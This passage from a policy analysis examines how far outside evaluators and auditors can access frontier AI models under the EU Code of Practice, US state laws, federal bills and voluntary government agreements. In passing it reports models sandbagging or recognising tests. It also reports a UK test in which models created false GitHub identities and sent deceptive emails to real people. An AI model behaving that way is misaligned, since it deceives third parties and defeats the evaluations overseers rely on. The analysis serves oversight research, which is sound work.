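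The Code defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Researchers can advance it without the developers' agreement, for example by showing that evaluators can use activations to detect sandbagging that they would miss by only querying the model.

Best practice will rarely be enough for evaluations before release, because the Code requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations and elicitation. Under its first recital, appropriate measures will often have to reach the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Developers must also keep a record of why they chose a particular standard and show it to the AI Office on request.

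### Do the three access levels match the Code?

Charnock and colleagues rely on different evidence for each match between their access levels and the Code's standards.

| Standard | Level | Main evidence for the match |
|---|---|---|
| **Best practice** | AL1: black-box access | Developers commonly allow queries before release; clauses of the Code on versions, information and time |
| **State of the art** | AL2: grey-box access | Developers have offered fine-tuning, sampling controls and log-probabilities in the past |
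| **More innovative** | AL3: white-box access | Researchers have tested the methods on open models, but evaluators had not piloted them on closed ones |

AL1 does not fit the glossary's definition of best practice well. It gives evaluators at least 20 business days, but the paper reports that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had only a week, so developers had evidently not accepted 20 days as normal. The paper instead infers much of AL1 from the text of the Code, and some of those inferences are doubtful. For example, it infers from Measure 3.5 that developers probably need to supply checkpoints from training, but that measure covers released versions and their less restricted counterparts.

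AL1 gives evaluators less information than the Code promises. Appendix 3.4 promises relevant training data and past results as appropriate, whereas AL1 includes only the topics of the data and assertions about internal tests. The paper notes that no leading developer appeared to have disclosed more about its training data, but that practice does not reduce what the Code calls for.

The case for AL2 is better. The paper cites OpenAI's earlier offers of fine-tuning and log-probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic had also given the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, several versions of their filters and details of how the filters worked. These examples show what was feasible, but they are weaker evidence of what was at the forefront of research, because researchers were already using white-box methods on open models.

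AL3 may therefore belong to the state of the art. The paper places it higher because of the lack of trials on closed models. That is reasonable if the "technology" in the glossary's definition must include a secure way to give outsiders access. But the definition doesn't require such trials, and Appendix 3.4 lists gradients and activations alongside chains of thought, which the paper assigns to AL1.

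The levels work better as a scale of access than as an interpretation of the three terms. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 where the decision to release depends on the results. This fits the Code's principle that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk, although many minor updates would be exempt from outside evaluation. For new flagship models, the paper's most useful conclusion is that AL2 was already "clearly within reach" of the leading developers.

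### Two ways to avoid an outside evaluation

A developer does not need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to the risk in question. The new model must meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on simple benchmarks of general and risk-specific abilities, although the developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
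- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

The reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

A cheaper, weaker version of an assessed flagship model would usually qualify, but a much more capable successor would not. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the exemption as covering a model "already proven comparably safe", which is a stricter test than the Code's. The developer makes the comparison itself, with a safety margin for uncertainty, and the third condition concerns only known differences. An outside evaluator might have found a harmful tendency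 that the developer missed. The exemption also removes the duty to give evaluators access after release. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

The other exemption applies when a developer cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The developer must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so developers will sometimes be unable to appoint one. But the Code does not address what happens when a qualified evaluator declines because the developer offers too little access or an unreasonable contract. The AI Office could treat such a search as inadequate, since otherwise a developer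 could qualify for the exemption by offering terms that evaluators would refuse.

The two exemptions can also combine. If a developer finds no external evaluators and completes a model's assessment without them, that model can become the reference for later models. Several models could then reach the market with no external evaluation.

### From the third draft to the final text

The first draft, according to The Decoder, called for independent testing before deployment "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators". Appendix 3.5 of the final text gives the AI Office no such role. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had 16 safety and security commitments, which the final text reduced to ten. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought that the third draft had considerably weakened the first draft's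 safeguards. It welcomed one improvement on the second draft that would make it harder for developers to exclude themselves from external assessment.

The law firm Slaughter and May reported that some industry bodies objected to this part of the third draft, calling the external risk assessments "burdensome". Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that wider access takes up developers' time, because staff have to set up safeguards and supervise the work, and that a long evaluation may delay a release. They suggest common standards to shorten negotiations and a dedicated liaison at each company.

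The final text partly answers the objection. Outsiders carry out only the model evaluations, while the developer still identifies the risks, estimates them and decides whether they are acceptable. The text also exempts models that add no material risk, for which repeated testing would be hardest to justify. The objection is weaker for a new flagship model, since even an expensive evaluation is a small part of such a project.

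The objection that the Code leaves too much open is stronger. Under the third draft's own principles, measures were supposed to be specific enough for developers to understand clearly how to meet them. "Adequate" access, which the glossary does not define, and internals "as appropriate" are not that specific. More precise terms would have helped evaluators too, although a fixed list of methods might soon have become outdated.

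### What a signature commits a developer to

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

The binding duties are in Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. The article does not require outside evaluators, although a recital to the Act mentions independent external testing as an option. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Act relatively vague about how developers should meet its requirements. The Code offers one way to meet them, which the Commission and the AI Board have judged adequate.

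The Code "does not impose obligations", according to the European Commission, and the law firm Paul, Weiss reads it the same way. Any fine for refusing an evaluator adequate access would therefore have to rest on a breach of the Act. However, a signatory that refuses such access can no longer cite full adherence to the Code as evidence of compliance. Even full adherence is not conclusive evidence, according to the Code's objectives as reproduced in *Code of Practice*, the unofficial edition by Zacherl (2025), one of the experts who led the drafting. For one year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026.

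A developer that does not sign the Code must show by other means that it complies with the Act. In its *General FAQ* (2025), the European Commission expects such a developer to explain how its measures meet the Act, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with the Code's. A company without outside evaluators would have to explain why its internal tests are enough. It could succeed, since Article 55 does not require outside evaluators. However, the Commission warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

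A signatory can withdraw at any time, and amendments bind only those that sign the new version. The AI Office will review the text at least every two years. Between reviews, what counts as best practice or the state of the art can change without a new signature.

An evaluator cannot sue to enforce these promises. Developers make them to show a regulator that they comply with the Act, and the evaluator is not a party to them. The Code provides no remedy for an evaluator that a developer turns away, and no evaluator can show that it was entitled to the work, because the developer chooses whom to appoint. An evaluator that receives too little access can report this to the AI Office, which may ask the developer to justify its decision. To have a claim of its own, the evaluator needs a contract with the developer that repeats the promises of Appendix 3.4, preferably replacing "as appropriate"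 with a list of the versions and internals it will receive.

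## Auditors' access under American state laws and federal bills

Three American states require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but only Illinois also makes them admit an auditor. Bills in Congress would give auditors or government testers wider access, and none has become law. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Measure | Status | Outside examination |
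|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** (California) | Law, in force since January 2026 | None required |
| **RAISE Act** (New York) | Law, takes effect in January 2027 | None required |
| **Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act** (Illinois) | Law; audits from January 2028 | Yearly compliance audit |
| **FRONTIER Act** | House bill of July 2026, since revised | July text: yearly audit, plus licensed verifiers at the largest developers |
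| **Great American AI Act** | House discussion draft of June 2026 | Licensed verifiers |
| **MONITOR Act** | Senate bill, late 2026 | Independent verifiers; approval before release |
| **SAFE AI Act** | House discussion draft, late 2026 | Government evaluators inside companies |
| **Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act** | Senate bill of 2025 | Testing programme in the Department of Energy |

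### California and New York

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, describes the state laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In California and New York, the main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must report how far third-party evaluators were involved.

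Neither law lets an evaluator demand access. A developer that used no outside evaluators could probably say so and still comply. But a developer could not describe two days of queries through a public account as a full evaluation, because both laws forbid materially false statements about risk.

The framework may help evaluators indirectly, since the developer has to follow what it publishes. If a framework promises outside testers a helpful-only model before each major release and the developer withholds it, the state can seek a penalty, although the testers themselves have no claim. This gives the developer a reason to keep any promise about access vague. The developer can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

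### The Illinois audit

The Illinois act closely follows the California and New York laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Levi and colleagues call the yearly audit "a significant step further". Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

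The auditor's right to "all materials reasonably necessary" includes unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the act. The Illinois General Assembly did not define "materials". The surrounding text suggests that the word means documents, because the only example is a set of documents and the developer may restrict note-taking and the copying, keeping or removal of materials. An auditor could argue that the list of examples is expressly open-ended and that a model is relevant to an audit of how the company tests it.

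The argument about necessity matters more, because the auditor only has to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act. A framework might commit the developer to testing whether each model can help with biological weapons, and to adding safeguards if the score passes a threshold. The auditor can use test records and interviews to check that staff ran the test, recorded the score and acted on it. Somebody would have to use the model to find out whether better elicitation would have raised the score, but the developer can say that this question is outside a compliance audit. The auditor has a better case for using the model if the records look incomplete or false.

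The act lets a developer impose security protocols to protect its trade secrets, confidential business information and cybersecurity, or to protect national security or public safety. These protocols may confine the auditor to the developer's premises and restrict note-taking, and the act does not require them to be reasonable or narrow. However, they cannot cancel the auditor's right of access. For example, an auditor allowed only one afternoon to read 2,000 pages of test logs, without taking notes, could fairly say that the developer had not granted access to the logs.

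The developer also chooses the auditor. It cannot tie payment to the result, and neither party can have a financial interest in the other, but the developer can still hire a firm that habitually asks only for documents.

### The two auditors in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed federal access clauses. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules and license "independent verification organizations" (verifiers).

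Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report on its models and on serious incidents. Companies above certain levels of revenue and AI spending would also have to admit a compliance auditor, and the largest would need a licensed verifier as well. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that roughly five companies would be in this last group.

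| | Compliance auditor (section 4(c)) | Licensed verifier (section 5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Which developers** | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in 36 months | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in 36 months |
| **Task** | Check that the developer follows its own framework | Judge whether the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate |
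| **Frequency** | Yearly | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
| **Access** | Timely access to materials, records, personnel, systems and other information reasonably necessary | The same, on request and unredacted |
| **Grounds for security protocols** | Trade secrets and confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security, public safety | Trade secrets and confidential business information |
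| **Limits on access** | Report describes the kind of information reviewed | Report must describe every material limit |

The bill's spending test would cover laboratories that the Illinois revenue threshold excludes. For example, a start-up that earned $60 million over three years while spending $2 billion on AI would need a compliance auditor under the bill, but its revenue would be far below the Illinois threshold.

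Both clauses give auditors more than the Illinois act does, which mentions neither staff nor systems and does not say that access must be timely. An auditor who can question the engineers who ran a test may learn that they stopped after one attempt at elicitation, which a written summary could easily omit. But the bill does not define "timely" and has no procedure for settling disputes over access while an audit is under way.

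A testing laboratory without a verifier's licence could gain access as a subcontractor. A verifier may subcontract part of an assessment to a specialist, which then stands "in the place of" the verifier and takes on its duties. A group with expertise in finding sandbagging could join an assessment this way. The verifier has to list its proposed subcontractors and their qualifications when it applies for a licence.

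The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first suitable licence being issued.

### What developers may restrict, and what follows a refusal

Section 4(c) repeats the Illinois wording on security protocols almost exactly, so a developer could forbid a compliance auditor from copying or keeping anything. Section 5(e) is stricter on the developer, requiring protocols for verifiers to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored", which implies that a developer should choose the least obstructive measure that protects its secrets. For example, if a locked-down laptop in a supervised room would keep the test records safe, a ban on all note-taking would be hard to justify.

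The difference in grounds could cause problems with versions without safeguards. A developer may want a verifier to use a helpful-only model only on the developer's premises, because a thief could use the model to plan an attack. Section 5(e) does not list public safety as a ground, so the developer would have to rely on trade secrecy. That should work for the weights, but it is a poor justification for barring the verifier from keeping, for example, the model's answers about pathogens. The omission may be a drafting error, since the redaction rules in the same section mention public safety and cybersecurity.

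Verifiers must also keep the materials that support each report for at least five years, so a developer could not impose a total ban on keeping evidence, though it could still require encrypted storage. The Under Secretary and the attorney general may ask to see this evidence, which gives developers another reason to care about what verifiers keep.

When a developer limits access, the verifier's report must describe any material limitation on "scope, access, or information." The report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot have the passage removed before the regulator reads it. The public sees a redacted copy. If officials think a redaction hides too much, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days.

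This duty depends on the verifier's candour, but the developer pays the verifier, which gives it a reason to stay silent. To counter this, the bill requires a senior member of the verifier's staff to certify that the report omits nothing material. A verifier that breaks its duties loses its licence. Compliance auditors do not have to make such a certification and have no licence to lose. Their reports need only describe the information they reviewed, as in Illinois.

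A developer that refuses access could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per day. Over a year, that would be up to $365 million, far below the EU's cap for the largest companies. But the US Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction, and a company that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court. An injunction could therefore get the auditor access, which the Commission's fines cannot do. State attorneys general who choose to take part could bring the same kind of action.

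Neither verifiers nor compliance auditors would have an express right to sue. A verifier may refer a violation to the attorney general, who decides whether to act. Section 4 has no such clause for compliance auditors, and a strict confidentiality agreement might discourage them from reporting a refusal of access.

### Does "systems" include the model?

The bill does not define "systems", and neither access clause mentions the model, its weights or its activations. If "systems" means only the company's computer systems, a verifier could inspect monitoring dashboards and incident logs but could not prompt the model.

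Developers have good textual arguments for that narrow reading. The bill defines "frontier model" and "model weight" and uses both terms elsewhere, so its drafters could have put them in the access clauses. American courts often presume that Congress had a reason for using a term in one section and leaving it out of another. Section 5(h) refers to changes in a developer's "model, system, or operations", which suggests that a model and a system are different things. "Systems" also comes after materials, records and personnel, which are what any company auditor examines.

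The verifier's best reply relies on section 9, which restricts what states may require, including rules that make developers give auditors access to an AI model, model weights, training data, source code "or other technical materials". The bill therefore treats weights as a kind of technical material, and section 5(e) gives verifiers "unredacted materials". On this argument, the meaning of "systems" hardly matters. The clause also ends with "all other information reasonably necessary", and weights and activations are plainly information.

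The verifier's duties also support the wider reading. The verifier must judge whether safeguards are enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and must send a supplementary report if "emergent model capabilities" overturn an earlier finding. It can hardly do either without knowing what the model can do. It could also lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

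A verifier could strengthen its claim to access before the first assessment through the plan of methods it must submit to obtain a licence. The Under Secretary must find every part of that plan adequate. If the approved plan includes probes for sandbagging, the developer would struggle to argue that access to activations is not reasonably necessary. The Under Secretary could also settle the question for all verifiers and developers by specifying levels of access in the minimum requirements for assessments.

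How far the right reaches would probably differ from one item to the next:

- **Weights.** A verifier could probably run calculations on them on the developer's servers but, as under the Code of Practice, would struggle to justify a copy.
- **Activations.** The software computes these afresh each time the model runs, so there is usually no stored record to hand over. The verifier would need permission to run the model and save them, which "systems" covers more naturally than "records" does.
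- **Helpful-only versions.** If the developer used such a version in its own risk tests, it can hardly call the same version unnecessary for checking those tests. If none exists, a right of access to existing systems probably does not oblige the developer to train one.
- **Fine-tuning.** This creates a changed model, and the bill speaks only of access. The Commission's regulation, by contrast, expressly mentions modifying the state of the system.

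As in Illinois, the same wording would usually give a compliance auditor less access, because the auditor has a narrower question to answer. The auditor might still ask to rerun a sample of the tests, much as a financial auditor counts some of the stock in a warehouse.

Under both the bill and the Illinois act, making a model available mainly for evaluation does not count as "deploying" it. A developer can therefore give an auditor access to an unreleased model without having to publish the report that a release requires.

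### The revised FRONTIER Act

Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version does not override stronger state laws and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says the two are still talking. Hashim, Irwin and Ford do not cover the auditors' access clauses in their summary, so the July wording may no longer be current.

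The July text would have barred states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers over third-party audits of catastrophic risk. This would have put Illinois's audit requirement in serious doubt, though the state might have argued that its obligations were not new because they had become law earlier that month. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the sponsors had already narrowed the override since the June draft, limiting it to catastrophic risk and leaving states their powers over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement.

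Dropping the override protects the Illinois audit, but it may weaken verifiers' claim to the weights. Their best argument relies on the list of technical materials in section 9, which is part of the override. Without that list, verifiers would need an access clause that explicitly covers the model.

A company could still satisfy both governments with a single audit. Illinois lets its emergency management agency designate a federal law whose audit and reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that chooses to follow the designated law counts as complying with the Illinois act to the extent that it meets the federal requirements. If it failed to meet them, for example by refusing a federal auditor, it would also violate Illinois law.

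### Other federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a larger package, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. That package was the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft dated 2 June. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, would have licensed the verifiers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that every large developer with over $500 million in annual revenue would have had to retain a verifier.

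Under the June draft, verifiers would have audited compliance with the transparency requirements. In July the sponsors gave such audits to ordinary auditors and assigned licensed verifiers to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The change meant fewer companies would need a verifier, but it gave verifiers much stronger grounds for examining the model itself.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent verifiers, but within a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues say that a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. This may secure more access than a detailed clause would, because a regulator could withhold approval until a verifier had seen enough. A developer that refused access would then lose sales. Under the July FRONTIER text, it could generally release the model and argue about access afterwards, unless the government issued an emergency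 order.

Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" one of the most promising suggestions. The draft SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, takes up the idea of working inside companies. Government staff there would test models before a developer uses them internally or releases them, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three current bills, but warn that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

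An official embedded at a company might still need its permission to load a checkpoint or switch off a filter, so the final bill would have to specify which tools and model versions the official may use. Being there daily does make it harder for the company to refuse some requests, because the official can see which versions its own researchers use. Embedding officials gives private evaluators no access.

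The oldest of these proposals is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the act would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which developers above a computing threshold would have to complete before release. The argument over "systems" does not arise here, because the bill's list of what the department may request includes the code, the training data and the model weights. Once it had the weights, the department would not need to request each kind of white-box access separately, but it would have to protect its copy from theft by hostile states.

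The two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation in September 2026, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill described here that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

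## Government and auditor access by agreement

Government testers have so far gained most of their access through agreements with developers. Before the Commission's powers began to apply in August 2026, US and UK officials had tested dozens of models, some without safeguards, with the developers' consent. In September 2026, six companies also promised the White House they would bring in outside auditors.

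### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency in the Department of Commerce. It announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

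The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. Developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments.

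A company has a reason to volunteer for classified testing, because most of its staff cannot see secret information about weapons or foreign hackers' methods and so cannot write test questions based on it. Microsoft said that testing for national security risks "necessarily must be a collaborative endeavour with governments", according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline.

NIST's announcement says that CAISI "frequently" gets versions without safeguards, which suggests that it does not always get them. The announcement does not mention weights, activations or fine-tuning, or explain what happens if a company declines a request. No external evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model by January 2026, so the original agreements had probably not led to such access by then.

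### The June order and the secret framework

President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models pass the threshold and so become "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether a model was covered and give the government early access to it.

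The order is a reduced version of a draft that Trump rejected on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it. His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Officials discussed the resulting framework with developers at the White House on 4 August but did not publish it. Its known terms come from unnamed sources and press reports, compiled in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

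| | June order | August framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | Above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Closed, state-of-the-art models that present national security risks |
| **Review period** | Up to 30 days before release to other "trusted partners" | Up to 30 days before release |
| **Version** | Not specified | As close to launch-ready as possible |
| **Reviewers** | NSA director decides which models are covered | Officials from several parts of the administration |
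| **Security** | Protection against leaks, hacking, misuse by insiders and theft of intellectual property | High-security environment, detailed access logs, limits on employees' use |

The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offered two days would still comply with the order. The order also provides for "access" without specifying a model version or any internals. Its threshold measures only hacking ability, so a model with dangerous knowledge of biology but modest hacking skills could fall outside it. The framework's reference to national security risks may close that gap, but Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined the term.

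A launch-ready model is better for testing safeguards than for testing capability, unless the company turns the safeguards off. The reported terms neither require nor forbid turning them off. The limit on employees' use would go beyond giving the government access, since Nolan understands it as restricting the company's own staff from using the model during the government's review.

The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. MacCarthy (2026) argues against this exclusion in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. A common defence of the exclusion is that testing these models' safeguards is pointless because users can easily remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, for instance by fine-tuning it.

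That reply does not fully answer the objection, because a closed model's developer can monitor or stop fine-tuning on its own servers. But the objection applies only to tests of safeguards. Reviewers could still measure what an open-weight model can do without its safeguards, which is how some users will run it. Once the weights are released, evaluators can study them without permission, but the developer cannot recall them. Review before release is therefore more valuable for open-weight models than for closed ones.

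Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge the reviews. If a company announces that the government has tested its model, customers cannot tell whether officials spent a month with a version without safeguards or an afternoon sending prompts. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) accepts that officials should keep details useful to attackers secret, but he sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the evaluation criteria, since targeted restrictions could protect the sensitive details. In a letter of 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates also asked Trump to publish the framework.

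### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up its institute inside a ministry in 2023, without an act of Parliament. The institute therefore began with no legal power to demand a model and has relied on developers' consent. It has still had much more access than ordinary users get, including to several versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's filters.

In July 2026 the institute tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the models internet access and turned off key filters against cyber misuse, according to Nolan. The models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations; Mythos 5 took 17 of them. They created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. The institute is now building network controls and real-time monitoring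 to catch such behaviour earlier.

The filters normally run on the developer's systems, so the institute probably needed both companies' cooperation to turn them off. But a model without filters may still have its refusal training, so these tests are not evidence that the institute had helpful-only versions.

The institute's disclosure of these results shows that an evaluator without legal powers can report findings that embarrass the companies it depends on for access. It is less clear whether its agreements guarantee this freedom or the companies chose not to object. The companies could also offer less access next time.

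### Outside auditors under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should have controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment, and an internal team that checks those controls. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports.

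Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the text leaves room for future "laws or regulations".

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, under the agreement, each company must hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order of the deadlines is also a problem, because a company may agree on the scope of the audit a month before it settles the standards that the auditor will check.

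The reported terms do not specify what an auditor may see and include nothing about documents, staff, model versions or internals. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act both contain rules on auditors' independence.

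An auditor can still argue for access based on the purpose of the audit. The accord covers whether controls are working, which is broader than whether a company has followed its own framework. To test whether a monitoring system catches a model that tries to break into other computers, an auditor would want to run such a model against it, because incident logs record only the attempts that the system or the staff noticed. But the company can refuse and offer the logs instead, and the auditor has nobody to appeal to.

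A company could make its promise firmer by using its published safety framework, which California can enforce, to name the model versions and records that auditors will receive.

### Agreements compared with enforceable access

Agreements have produced more access than legal powers have. CAISI and the British institute have worked with versions that had fewer safeguards, whereas the Commission has not publicly used its power to demand access to a model. Agreements are also quicker to make. American officials took about two months to turn the June order into a framework, while the AI Act was in force for two years before the Commission could enforce its rules on these models.

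Trust may be another reason. Developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. A company that lets the Office look for hidden abilities may help it build a case for a fine. CAISI cannot impose fines, so a company risks less by showing it an unsafeguarded model. But a company can still release a model after CAISI finds a serious problem, unless another part of the government intervenes.

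Agreements are easier to revise than statutes. CAISI's agreements were drafted to allow a rapid response to advances in AI, and a new version could add access to fine-tuning or activations without waiting for Congress. But agreements can also change for political reasons. According to NIST, CAISI renegotiated its first two to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A later administration could renegotiate for less access.

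A developer that sets the terms can also withhold the access that matters most. OpenAI barred the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack from querying the main model involved. The Commission could have demanded access to a model that the Act covers, but the researchers could only accept OpenAI's terms or withdraw.

Companies may have less freedom to refuse a government than the word "voluntary" implies. On 12 June 2026, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing national security. The government and the company disagreed about a possible jailbreak. According to RUSI, Anthropic suspended access for all customers. The government then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models returned (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model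 evaluation framework*). OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave the government early access to another model that month.

Lutnick also oversees CAISI, so developers negotiate test access with a department that has shown it can take their products off the market. This is why MacCarthy calls the August framework "voluntary in name only." The timing is consistent with his view but does not prove it, because OpenAI had cooperated with CAISI for almost two years before the June order.

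Such pressure is a poor substitute for a legal right of access. An export control can stop a company from selling a model, but it does not specify which version testers should receive or for how long. The pressure also affects companies unequally. According to RUSI's analysis, each company bargains alone when there is no common standard, and a company already in dispute with the government has little room to refuse. A company on good terms with the White House might be able to offer less access. The EU's rules at least require the Commission to give reasons for each demand and allow the company to challenge the demand in court.

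Private auditors have no legal powers or export controls to back them. An auditor hired under the accord can threaten to resign, but the company can hire a less demanding firm and still meet its commitment.

A regulator with legal powers can also negotiate. On 1 June 2026 the Commission confirmed an agreement on access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). That was two months before the Commission could fine a company for refusing access. If a developer now narrows the access it agreed to give, the Commission can adopt a formal decision where Article 92 allows one, whereas CAISI would have to renegotiate or ask another part of the government to apply pressure.

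## What queries miss and what a view of the internals adds

Someone has to decide what kind of access an evaluation needs, whether that access comes from a regulator's demand or a contract. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats queries as the minimum for any audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. Later experiments on models with planted faults and on commercial models partly answer that question.

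### What queries can establish

Queries can prove that a model has an ability. If it writes a working attack on a piece of software, evaluators don't need to read its activations to establish that it can. Queries also show the behaviour users will see, and the same test works on any model, whatever its internal design.

Queries provide much weaker evidence that a model cannot or will not do something than that it can. If an evaluator sends *n* prompts and never sees a harmful action, the true rate is probably below about 3/*n* (with 95 per cent confidence), so 3,000 harmless answers suggest a rate under 0.1 per cent. This holds only if the test prompts resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use. A model that recognises tests or deliberately underperforms breaks the second condition, and sending more prompts does not help.

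METR warned about sandbagging in its evaluation of o3. The scores showed the least that o3 could do, and treating them as an upper limit required assuming that o3 had performed as well as it could.

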